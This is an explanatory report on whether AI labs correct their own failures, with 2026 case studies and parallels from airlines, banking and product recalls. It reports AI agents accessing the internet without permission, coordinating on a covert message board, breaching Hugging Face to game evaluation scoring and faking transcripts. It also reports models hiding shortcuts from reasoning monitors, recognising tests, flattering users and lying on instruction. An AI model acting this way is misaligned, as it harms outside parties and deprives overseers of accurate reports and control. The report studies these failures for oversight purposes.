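Embedded evaluators can see much of what labs leave out of their reports. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

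In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Some redactions are reasonable, since a full report on a lab's security might help a thief. But labs also keep a great deal else confidential, including computing budgets and launch plans, which outsiders would need to judge the labs' incentives. OpenAI can only request that an evaluator delay publication, but an evaluator that depends on the company for access may find it hard to refuse, and a report is much less useful if it comes out after the model it describes has been replaced. The agreements are too new to know how heavily the labs will edit the reports.

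Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR can publish, while the law keeps bank examiners' reports confidential, so customers and investors may learn more from METR.

Evaluators had already found a good deal with less access. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its own tests of models that developers had shared with it. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Future incidents may be harder to catch. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. Evaluators who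 read a lab's logs therefore need to know that the logs are accurate.

Outside testing has other weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some outside testers, which may compromise the testers' independence. Hackers also have reason to target evaluators with inside access. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems.

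### How a measure can improve while conduct does not

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs read this text to check whether a model is cheating. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A regulator that tracked only the first figure would have thought the model had become much more honest.

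A monitor counts only the shortcuts it can detect. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts and mentions 900 of them. If training teaches it to mention only 400, the count falls by 56%, although the model still takes 1,000. Google cited its accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

If a lab has 20 incidents a year and reports 10, it can halve its published total by reporting 5. A lab that improves its monitoring may look worse, because it finds incidents it would previously have missed. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, but a rival with a lower count might not have searched as thoroughly. If customers and investors punish whichever lab reports the most incidents, they give every lab a reason to monitor less closely.

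Tests before release have a related weakness. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would with real users, and models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that testers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result.

Cheating can distort results in the other direction by making a model look more capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. OpenAI says that evaluators should explain how they checked for problems such as cheating and refusals to do the task. Readers can look for these checks too, since a score reported without them may reflect problems with the test more than the model's ability.

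### Which of the five links outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of the links in the market prediction much better than others.

| Link | Best evidence today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the harm | Lawsuits, victims' complaints, disclosed incidents | The harm that nobody noticed |
| Somebody traces it to the lab | Court records, chat logs, investigations | Logs that only the lab holds |
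| The lab pays | Verdicts, fines, data on customers who leave | Private settlements, insurance prices |
| The expected payment exceeds the gain | Executives' statements, announced delays | The lab's own estimates before release |
| Correction comes before serious harm | Withdrawn updates, published fixes | Near misses |

Payment is the easiest link to check, because courts publish verdicts and card data show when customers leave. But a regulator also needs to know how large the payments are compared with the harm. Suppose labs pay $10 million in a year for bad legal advice their chatbots gave tenants. That is a strong incentive if the advice did $12 million of harm and a weak one if it did $200 million. The regulator can see the $10 million but would have to estimate the harm, perhaps by surveying tenants or asking to study a sample of chat logs.

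Outsiders can't currently check whether a lab expects to pay more than it would gain from a release, because that depends on what its managers believe beforehand. The best evidence would be internal memos that compare the cost of a delay with the likely losses from an accident. A court might obtain these memos after a disaster, and an embedded evaluator might see them earlier if its agreement with the lab covers business decisions as well as safety tests.

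Outsiders can check whether a lab corrects frequent errors in time. They could see, for example, that OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering version of ChatGPT within days. But a clean record is weak evidence that a lab is keeping the risk of rare disasters low. If each release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a hundred releases will all pass safely about 99% of the time. If the risk is ten times as high, they will still all pass safely about 90% of the time.

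Much of the available evidence comes from legal duties or voluntary access, not from market pressure. SB 53 requires large labs to publish their safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. A state investigation revealed OpenAI's count of lost agents, and the embedded evaluators need the labs' consent. Labs may let evaluators in partly for commercial reasons, since large customers might then trust the labs more. Gray Swan also started its tracker without needing a law or an invitation. But a government that trusted the market enough to repeal or override the disclosure laws would lose some of the evidence it needed to check whether that trust was justified.

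## How quickly labs correct themselves after a failure

The fifth and last link in the market prediction is that developers correct a fault before it does serious harm. The dates of many failures at AI labs are now public, so we can measure how long each correction took and ask what prompted it.

### A test with four stages

Start the clock when the failure begins, and record how long it takes to reach each stage:

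1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Attribution: somebody traces the problem to a developer and a fault.
3. Cost: the developer loses money, customers or time because of it.
4. Lasting change: the developer trains, tests or guards its models differently, so the next one is less likely to fail in the same way.

Withdrawing a faulty version stops the harm, but it isn't a lasting change, because the next version may have the same fault.

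A quick correction counts as self-correction only if the lab made it to avoid losing money. A lab might also act because the law requires it, its staff object, journalists embarrass it, or its managers think it is right. These causes overlap, since bad press can drive away customers, but timing can rule some of them out. A lawsuit filed after a repair can explain it only if the lab expected the lawsuit. The kind of fault repaired also helps identify the cause. If market pressure is the main cause, labs should be quickest to fix the faults that bother paying customers.

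### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and it finished the release the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

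Users quickly noticed GPT‑4o's flattery because it showed up in ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They knew immediately which product was responsible. OpenAI could easily withdraw the model because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version.

OpenAI's reasons for acting are less clear. Users' preferences had helped cause the fault, because the update added a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes, taken together, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' complaints after the release helped reveal the problem, but there is no sign that OpenAI lost many subscribers in three days. Embarrassment and the company's own rules, which already discouraged flattery, explain the withdrawal better than lost sales. OpenAI may still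 have expected to lose sales later if people stopped trusting ChatGPT's answers.

On May 2, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to block a launch over bad behavior even when users' ratings were good. These changes didn't end flattery, which Cheng and colleagues found in all 11 models they tested for their paper later that year. But in September 2026, OpenAI blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026).

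### Grok's repeated failures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sometimes corrected its Grok chatbot within a day, only for Grok to fail again in a different way. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. On July 8, less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, removed it and apologized on July 12.

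The third failure took longer to correct. In late December 2025, people began using Grok to sexualize photographs of real women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the site to paying subscribers. On January 14, it said it would stop everyone from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothes. Between those dates, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.

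Governments and the press seem to have caused this correction. Market pressure can't easily explain the first restriction, because it left the feature available to paying users. Most of the victims weren't paying for Grok, so they couldn't punish xAI by canceling.

xAI's business kept growing. It launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the Hitler posts, and less than a week after them the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same as its rivals got. In January 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion while the image scandal was in the news, though the investors had probably agreed to the deal earlier.

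Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks which AI companies its American business customers pay. In July 2026, 4% of them paid xAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. The increase that month was xAI's largest since July 2025, the month of both the Hitler posts and Grok 4. By October, the share had reached 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which credits Grok's coding tools and a popular agent. (xAI is now part of SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI.)

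Grok's share is still small compared with Anthropic's 44.8% and OpenAI's 40.6%, so it might have grown faster with a clean record. But a company that buys a coding tool may not care much about what the same chatbot does to people on X.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in training left a note for other agents on May 12, on a server they were supposed to use only to download software. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on duty advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

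The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents set up a new message board the next day, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, it blamed an autonomous AI system but didn't know whose. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they were already revoked. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realized its agents were the attackers. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

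OpenAI took eight days to detect the problem and nine to trace it, counting from the break-in on July 11. Detection took 54 days if counted from the agents' first unauthorized access to the internet. The longer figure is more useful to a regulator, because OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in by stopping the tests in June.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behavior using about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so they could trick it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot. The investigators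 did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked, so their findings are good evidence about the failure but not about the correction.

OpenAI made expensive changes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

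The most important lasting change is that OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July but had not run them on these evaluations.

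### Why OpenAI changed course

Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI says it is also slowing down because its forthcoming Astra model might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. But it reached that conclusion on August 7, after Altman had talked about the pause around the end of July. The breach therefore probably started the pause, and Astra gave OpenAI a reason to keep some of the restrictions.

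Others were also pressing OpenAI. Within days, executives at other AI companies demanded a fuller explanation, and journalists questioned OpenAI's president, who avoided answering (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Employees of the leading labs soon signed the petition on slowing development. California's lawsuit came in November, after the pause, so it could have caused the pause only if OpenAI had expected it.

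Altman's alarm probably mattered most, with help from staff and the press. Commercial pressure may have pushed the other way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists market pressure among the factors that would determine how long such efforts lasted. It also notes that OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety or ethics.

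OpenAI's disclosure may have helped bring other problems to light. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September the leading labs were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done something problematic. The number of incidents partly reflects how hard the labs were looking for them.

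### What customers did after the breach

OpenAI grew after the breach, which happened at the start of the third quarter. In August, it said it had more than a billion weekly users (Financial Express, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*), and in its DevDay recap of September 29, it put the figure at 1.2 billion. It told prospective investors that its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had grown 77% in the third quarter and was approaching $50 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

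These figures don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI lost users because of the breach. If it would have had 1.25 billion users otherwise, the breach left it with 50 million fewer. To measure the effect, we would need to compare OpenAI's growth before and after July 21 with that of a similar lab that had no incident. If OpenAI's growth fell behind that lab's only after July 21, the breach would be a likely reason.

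Ramp's data allow a rough version of this comparison. The table shows the monthly percentage-point change in the share of businesses that paid each lab. The June figures come from Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI minus Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | −0.1 | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| July | +0.23 | +1.1 | −0.87 |
| August | +0.09 | +0.34 | −0.25 |
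| September | +1.12 | +0.25 | +0.87 |
| October | 0 | +1.1 | −1.1 |

The last column rose in August, when it should have fallen if the breach had sent many businesses from OpenAI to Anthropic. The index can pick up sudden shifts, such as the one in April, when Anthropic gained 3.8 points and OpenAI lost 2.9 (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)).

But Anthropic is a poor comparison, because it soon admitted to similar incidents. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that both labs also cut their prices around August. The index counts a business as a customer however little it pays, and about 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on the two labs, so a few large customers could have cut their spending sharply without changing the index. Contracts probably didn't stop many customers from leaving, since Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* describes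 them as "not particularly restrictive".

A better study would compare large customers that let OpenAI's agents into their own systems with customers that only use its chatbot, since the first group had more to fear. For consumers, daily counts of app uninstalls in the days after July 21 would show whether they reacted to the breach at all. Those counts made the reaction to the Pentagon dispute easy to see because the average daily change over the previous month had been only 9%, according to Lee.

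OpenAI's customers may not have had much reason to leave after the breach. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face bore the harm, so a customer who cared only about service could reasonably have stayed.

### Anthropic's results in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's models improved a great deal on a related test. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach, and checked whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A third model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

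The rate fell by 92%, and two newer models had similarly low rates, so the drop was probably not due to chance. Mythos 5 came out in June and Opus 5.5 in September, so Anthropic seems to have fixed most of the problem in about three months.

Some of the improvement may exist only in tests, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In a British government evaluation, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Progress was also uneven. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1, the version in between, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, though the company rated the incident low severity.

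Market pressure could explain the improvement, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have reason to want agents that stay within their permissions. Mythos 5.1's record on honesty fits this explanation. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie. Those instructions come from the businesses that build products on the model, so the lies are more likely to hurt the businesses' users than the businesses themselves. A lab that responded only to paying customers would fix the sandbox problem before the dishonesty.

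However, other labs sell agents to the same kinds of customers, and not all of them have improved. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs, yet in October businesses were adopting xAI's products faster than any other lab's. Those buyers couldn't have seen Gray Swan's results, which came out in December, and this suggests they knew little about how the agent behaved.

The government had also put pressure on Anthropic. Before the June export controls, Treasury Secretary Bessent had pressed the company to voluntarily take down Mythos and its version for wider use, Fable, according to The Straits Times. Then the July breach made sandbox escapes national news. Anthropic might have fixed the problem without any of this, because many of its staff joined to work on safety. Customers probably gave it more reason to act, but there is no evidence that it was losing them over this fault.

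### Correction times and release intervals

The table puts the cases side by side. Grok has two rows because its failures had different causes.

| Case | Failure began | Detected | Traced | Cost to the developer | Lasting change | Probable main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | Immediately | Embarrassment, work on the withdrawal | New launch rules announced May 2 | Users' complaints, company's own standards |
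| Grok's Hitler posts | July 7–8, 2025 | July 8 | Immediately | No clear loss of business | Changed instructions by July 12 | Press and public anger |
| Grok's sexualized images | Late December 2025 | By early January 2026 | Immediately | Blocked in two countries from January 10 | Limits announced January 14 | Governments, press |
| Hugging Face breach | May 12, 2026 (first note), July 11 (break-in) | July 19 by OpenAI | July 20 | Training pause, monitoring, later a lawsuit | New monitoring by August 18 | Managers' alarm, staff, press |
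| Mythos 5 in the sandbox | By June 9, 2026 | Unknown | Immediately | No known loss of customers | Low rates by September | Unclear, possibly customers and government |

Whether these times are short enough depends partly on how often labs release models. If a lab needs T weeks to make a lasting change and releases a model every R weeks, it will release about T/R models before the change is complete.

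OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. It announced new launch rules eight days after the update that made the model flatter users, long before another update was due. Anthropic published its safety report for Mythos Preview, *System Card* (2026), on April 7 and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 nine weeks later, on June 9. If the sandbox correction took three months, one or two models could have come out in the meantime.

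In the Hugging Face case, 14 weeks passed between the first note on the message board and the announcement of the new monitoring. During that time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running that model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity that METR and Redwood studied. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment. A fault may therefore get worse when a lab is slow to correct it, because the lab keeps training models to repeat it.

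Labs can avoid this problem by delaying releases. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier lab has done so over cyber risks. But a lab that delays each release until it has corrected the last model's faults gives its rivals time to catch up.

### Harms that can't wait for a correction

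The total harm from a frequent error is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the number of days before the correction. Suppose a chatbot's wrong date causes ten tenants a day to miss an eviction deadline, and each loses $5,000. The tenants lose $250,000 in total if the developer corrects the date in five days, and $5 million if the correction takes 100 days. The developer can compensate them for at least some of these losses.

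Correcting a fault quickly helps less when a single event does $10 billion of damage in a day, because most of the harm has happened by the time anyone detects the fault. The market can still punish the developer and make others more careful, but this doesn't help the people already hurt.

Correcting the fault after release worked best for GPT-4o because the fault was common, users could see it, and OpenAI could restore the old model. Grok's sexualized images were also common and visible, but a woman whose picture has spread across the internet can't get every copy deleted. The Hugging Face breach was rare, and OpenAI's customers couldn't see it. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials, but agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

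Labs might still prevent rare disasters if smaller accidents came first and they learned from them. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and its new monitoring may prevent something worse. But a regulator can't count on labs to act on warnings, since in the same case OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June and the tests continued.

Some disasters may give no useful warning. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, the developer might learn about it only after people fell ill. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater has said it may take AI "killing people" before anyone tries to curb it.

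## What happened when other industries were trusted to keep themselves safe

AI labs' public failures go back only a few years, and none has been a large disaster. Airlines, investment banks, carmakers, drug companies and firms that hold personal data have longer records. The same questions apply to each: what people predicted, which safety rules stayed in force, what anyone monitored, what happened, and whether researchers can separate the market's effect from other causes. That separation is difficult even for the airlines, which supporters of light regulation often cite, and the banks, which opponents often cite.

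### Airlines after 1978

In 1978, Congress ended federal control of American airlines' fares and routes. Supporters expected cheaper flights. Critics predicted that price competition would make airlines skimp on maintenance and training.

The critics of airline deregulation seem to have been wrong about the overall safety record. Rose's *Fear of Flying* (1991) reports that accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Flying was already getting safer, so the better test is whether the improvement slowed, and she found no significant break in the trend. One study of 42 jet engines found that airlines went longer between maintenance shop visits, but that engines were no more likely to shut down. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article in a Cato Institute magazine, also found no harm to safety between 1964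 and 1986. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* counts 46 fatal accidents involving American carriers in the 1970s and 30 in the 1990s. Both think tanks favor deregulation, but Rose takes no side and her figures support the same conclusion.

Airline deregulation may have saved lives on the roads, because cheaper tickets persuaded some people to fly instead of drive. One estimate was about 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought that implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more people a year than died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years.

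However, Congress deregulated airline prices, not safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still licensed pilots, certified aircraft and inspected maintenance, and federal investigators still examined crashes. The record therefore shows that safety can improve alongside price competition under strict rules, but not what airlines would have done without those rules.

In 1978, the FAA tightened its rules on small commuter airlines' pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. The airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which the new rules addressed. Passengers had presumably been just as afraid of crashing before 1978, which suggests that their fear alone had not made the airlines as safe. But one group of commuter airlines, part of the larger Allegheny system, had matched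 the big jets' safety record over the 1970s. A large company may police its partners well when they operate under its name.

### Profits and accidents

Airlines might still cut corners when money is short. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modeled an airline's expected accidents in a year as

D × exp(a + bM + other factors)

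where D is the number of departures and M is the previous year's operating margin, or profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The other factors include flight length, experience and the year. She estimated b at −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher therefore changes the exponent by about −0.074, and she put the fall in accidents at 7.4%, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

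The estimated link between profits and safety is imprecise, but it was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This counts against the explanation that some managers are just good at both. The link seemed strongest among smaller carriers and was unclear for the largest, perhaps because the FAA watched large carriers more closely.

A later study by Peter Madsen, however, found that 133 American airlines were safest between 1990 and 2007 when their finances were either much better or much worse than usual, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Madsen argues that airlines are at most risk when they are close to a profit goal and small savings could decide whether they reach it. A regulator watching AI labs might therefore worry about a lab that is close to a revenue target as well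 as one that is short of cash.

### Whether passengers punish a crash

Investors and passengers react to crashes, but not by much. Two studies that Rose reviews found that an airline's shares fell 1.5% to 2.3% in the two days after a fatal crash, with the larger figure for crashes caused by pilot error. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of that larger loss. Before deregulation, passenger demand hardly changed after a crash. After deregulation, an airline may have lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, though this estimate rests on only 13 crashes.

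Passengers also forgot quickly. After a DC-10 crashed in Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the people who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10% of normal. The manufacturer had lost far more after a 1979 DC-10 crash, when its market value fell about 10% in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the fleet. Investors may have worried more about FAA action than about losing passengers.

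Reputation may still be a strong incentive for safety when reactions to accidents are small. Even a careful airline will occasionally crash, so passengers may learn little from one accident. And if passengers would abandon any airline they caught cutting corners, airlines might never cut them, and researchers would have no punishment to measure. Rose concludes that we can't tell from these studies whether reputation works very well or not at all. Studies of how OpenAI's customers behaved after the Hugging Face breach will have the same difficulty.

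### The investment banks' voluntary supervision

The banking record is a more direct test of trusting companies' own judgment, because the regulator relaxed a safety rule. Securities firms must hold capital, which is their owners' money that absorbs losses. They calculate it by making deductions for risky assets, so smaller deductions let them do more business with the same money. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest firms calculate these deductions with their own mathematical models. In return, their parent companies accepted SEC supervision.

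The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) predicted that better internal risk management would make large losses less likely and stop one firm's problems from spreading. The SEC expected capital deductions to fall by about 40%, or $13 billion across 11 firms, and valued the freed capital at $26 million a year. It had asked for comments on costs and benefits and received none, though one person questioned using models to lower capital requirements.

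The SEC kept some protections. Participating firms needed at least $500 million of net capital, had to warn the SEC if a broader measure of capital fell below $5 billion, and filed monthly reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that the parent companies also had to report capital ratios and meet liquidity requirements, meant to ensure that a firm had enough ready cash. On paper, this was much better oversight than in the oil pipeline case, where the courts found that a monitor was missing.

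The SEC directly supervised five investment banks under the program. In March 2008, one of them, Bear Stearns, ran out of willing lenders and sold itself to JPMorgan with support from the Federal Reserve. By late September, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), Bear Stearns was complying with the SEC program's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff knew that it held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers were short of staff and mortgage expertise, but they did not make the firm correct these problems.

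SEC chairman Christopher Cox concluded in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". Firms could leave the program whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's power over them. The embedded evaluators at AI labs have a similar problem because they depend on the labs' consent.

But the evidence against voluntary supervision is less decisive than Cox made it sound. The inspector general did not try to determine why Bear Stearns failed. A month later, Cox told Congress that the capital standards behind the program had also proved insufficient for commercial banks, which were under mandatory supervision. A mandatory program with the same inadequate standards might have failed in the same way.

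### Britain's regulator and Alan Greenspan

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had relied on the market more openly. The Independent explained that the FSA used to assume that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers are better placed than regulators to identify risk. In February 2009, the FSA's new chairman, Lord Turner, told members of Parliament that this philosophy "in retrospect was wrong", according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009). He added that the FSA had not seen it as its job to question banks' strategies.

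A month later, he published the FSA's *The Turner Review*, which examines how far the crisis undermined the belief that financial markets correct themselves. According to Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009), the review blames the crisis on global economic imbalances, financial innovation of little social value and weak rules on capital and liquidity, all of which rested on "exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets". MPA's *Lord Turner says regulation can no longer be based on rational and self-correcting markets* quotes Turner as saying that a global market economy is still the best route to prosperity, but that market discipline of banks' strategies had often proved ineffective.

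Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years, told a House committee in October 2008 that he had "made a mistake in presuming" that banks' self-interest made them best able to protect their own shareholders, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress. His mistake matters for AI because it concerned banks' failure to protect their own shareholders, rather than the harm they caused outsiders.

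Greenspan gave two explanations. One was that lenders sold mortgages on so quickly that they thought they had none of their own money at risk, so they stopped checking whether borrowers could pay. A regulator can address this by making lenders keep part of the risk, and Greenspan recommended that the firms that package loans into securities keep some of those securities. The other was that banks' risk models drew on about two decades of data from good times. Making a firm keep part of the risk doesn't solve this problem, because the firm sincerely believes the risk is small.

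Economists still disagree about how much of the risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis came from executives' pay and how much from their failure to see the danger. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, so the gamble paid well for them personally. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the crisis, and perhaps worse. Many of those executives kept their shares and lost fortunes, which suggests that they didn't see the danger.

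Defenders of markets can fairly reply that lenders to large banks may have expected a government rescue, which would have given them less reason to check what the banks were doing. On this view, the crisis shows what happens when a government weakens market discipline. But a regulator has to deal with the market that exists. If investors came to believe that the United States would never let a leading AI lab fail, for example because of rivalry with China, they too would have less reason to discipline it.

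### Product recalls

Recalls are a better place to measure market punishment, because there are many of them and their dates are known. Researchers measure it with event studies. Suppose a carmaker is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in line with the stock market. If the market rises 1% on the day of a recall and the carmaker's shares fall 2%, the recall seems to have cost shareholders 3%, or $300 million. If repairing the cars costs $100 million, something else accounts for the other $200 million.

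Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that when American drugs and cars were recalled, the producers' shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of destroying or repairing the products. This suggests that companies have a strong reason to avoid defects. Shareholders of competing companies also lost money, though they should have gained if customers had simply moved to safer rivals.

Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls. They corrected dates and removed cases in which other news could have moved the share price, and found little evidence of significant losses for either the recalling company or its competitors. Their criticism did not cover the drug recalls. Barber and Darrough (1996) studied a longer period and again found losses after car recalls, so investors probably do punish carmakers for recalls, but it is uncertain by how much.

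The extra loss may reflect the expected cost of lawsuits or new rules rather than any damage to reputation. Dranove and Olsen (1994) studied announcements about dangerous drugs around the time of the 1962 drug law and attributed much of the share-price damage to the prospect of tougher regulation. If they are right, a government that promised never to regulate would remove part of the punishment that people credit to the market.

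A recall also happens only after somebody finds the defect. American law requires carmakers to report safety defects, and a federal agency can order recalls, but some General Motors engineers knew about problems with an ignition switch for roughly a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Although buyers knew who had made their cars, for years they didn't know that the switch was to blame.

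### Data breaches

Investors usually react only mildly when a company loses control of people's personal data. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found that shares fell by about 0.6% around the announcement, but the effect soon became statistically insignificant. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), studying internet security breaches more broadly, found a larger loss of about 2.1% over two days. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) found a significant loss only when attackers had reached confidential information. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) likewise found significant losses for attacks that exposed personal financial data, and those losses exceeded the direct costs.

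A share price reflects what a breach will cost the company rather than the harm to its victims, so a small fall doesn't show that the breach did little harm. In September 2017, for example, the credit bureau Equifax announced a breach that affected about 147 million people. Most of them had never chosen to do business with Equifax, whose customers were mainly banks and other companies that bought credit reports. Its shares lost about a third of their value within days, an unusually strong reaction, but had roughly recovered two years later, when Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 per person affected, to settle claims by federal agencies and states.

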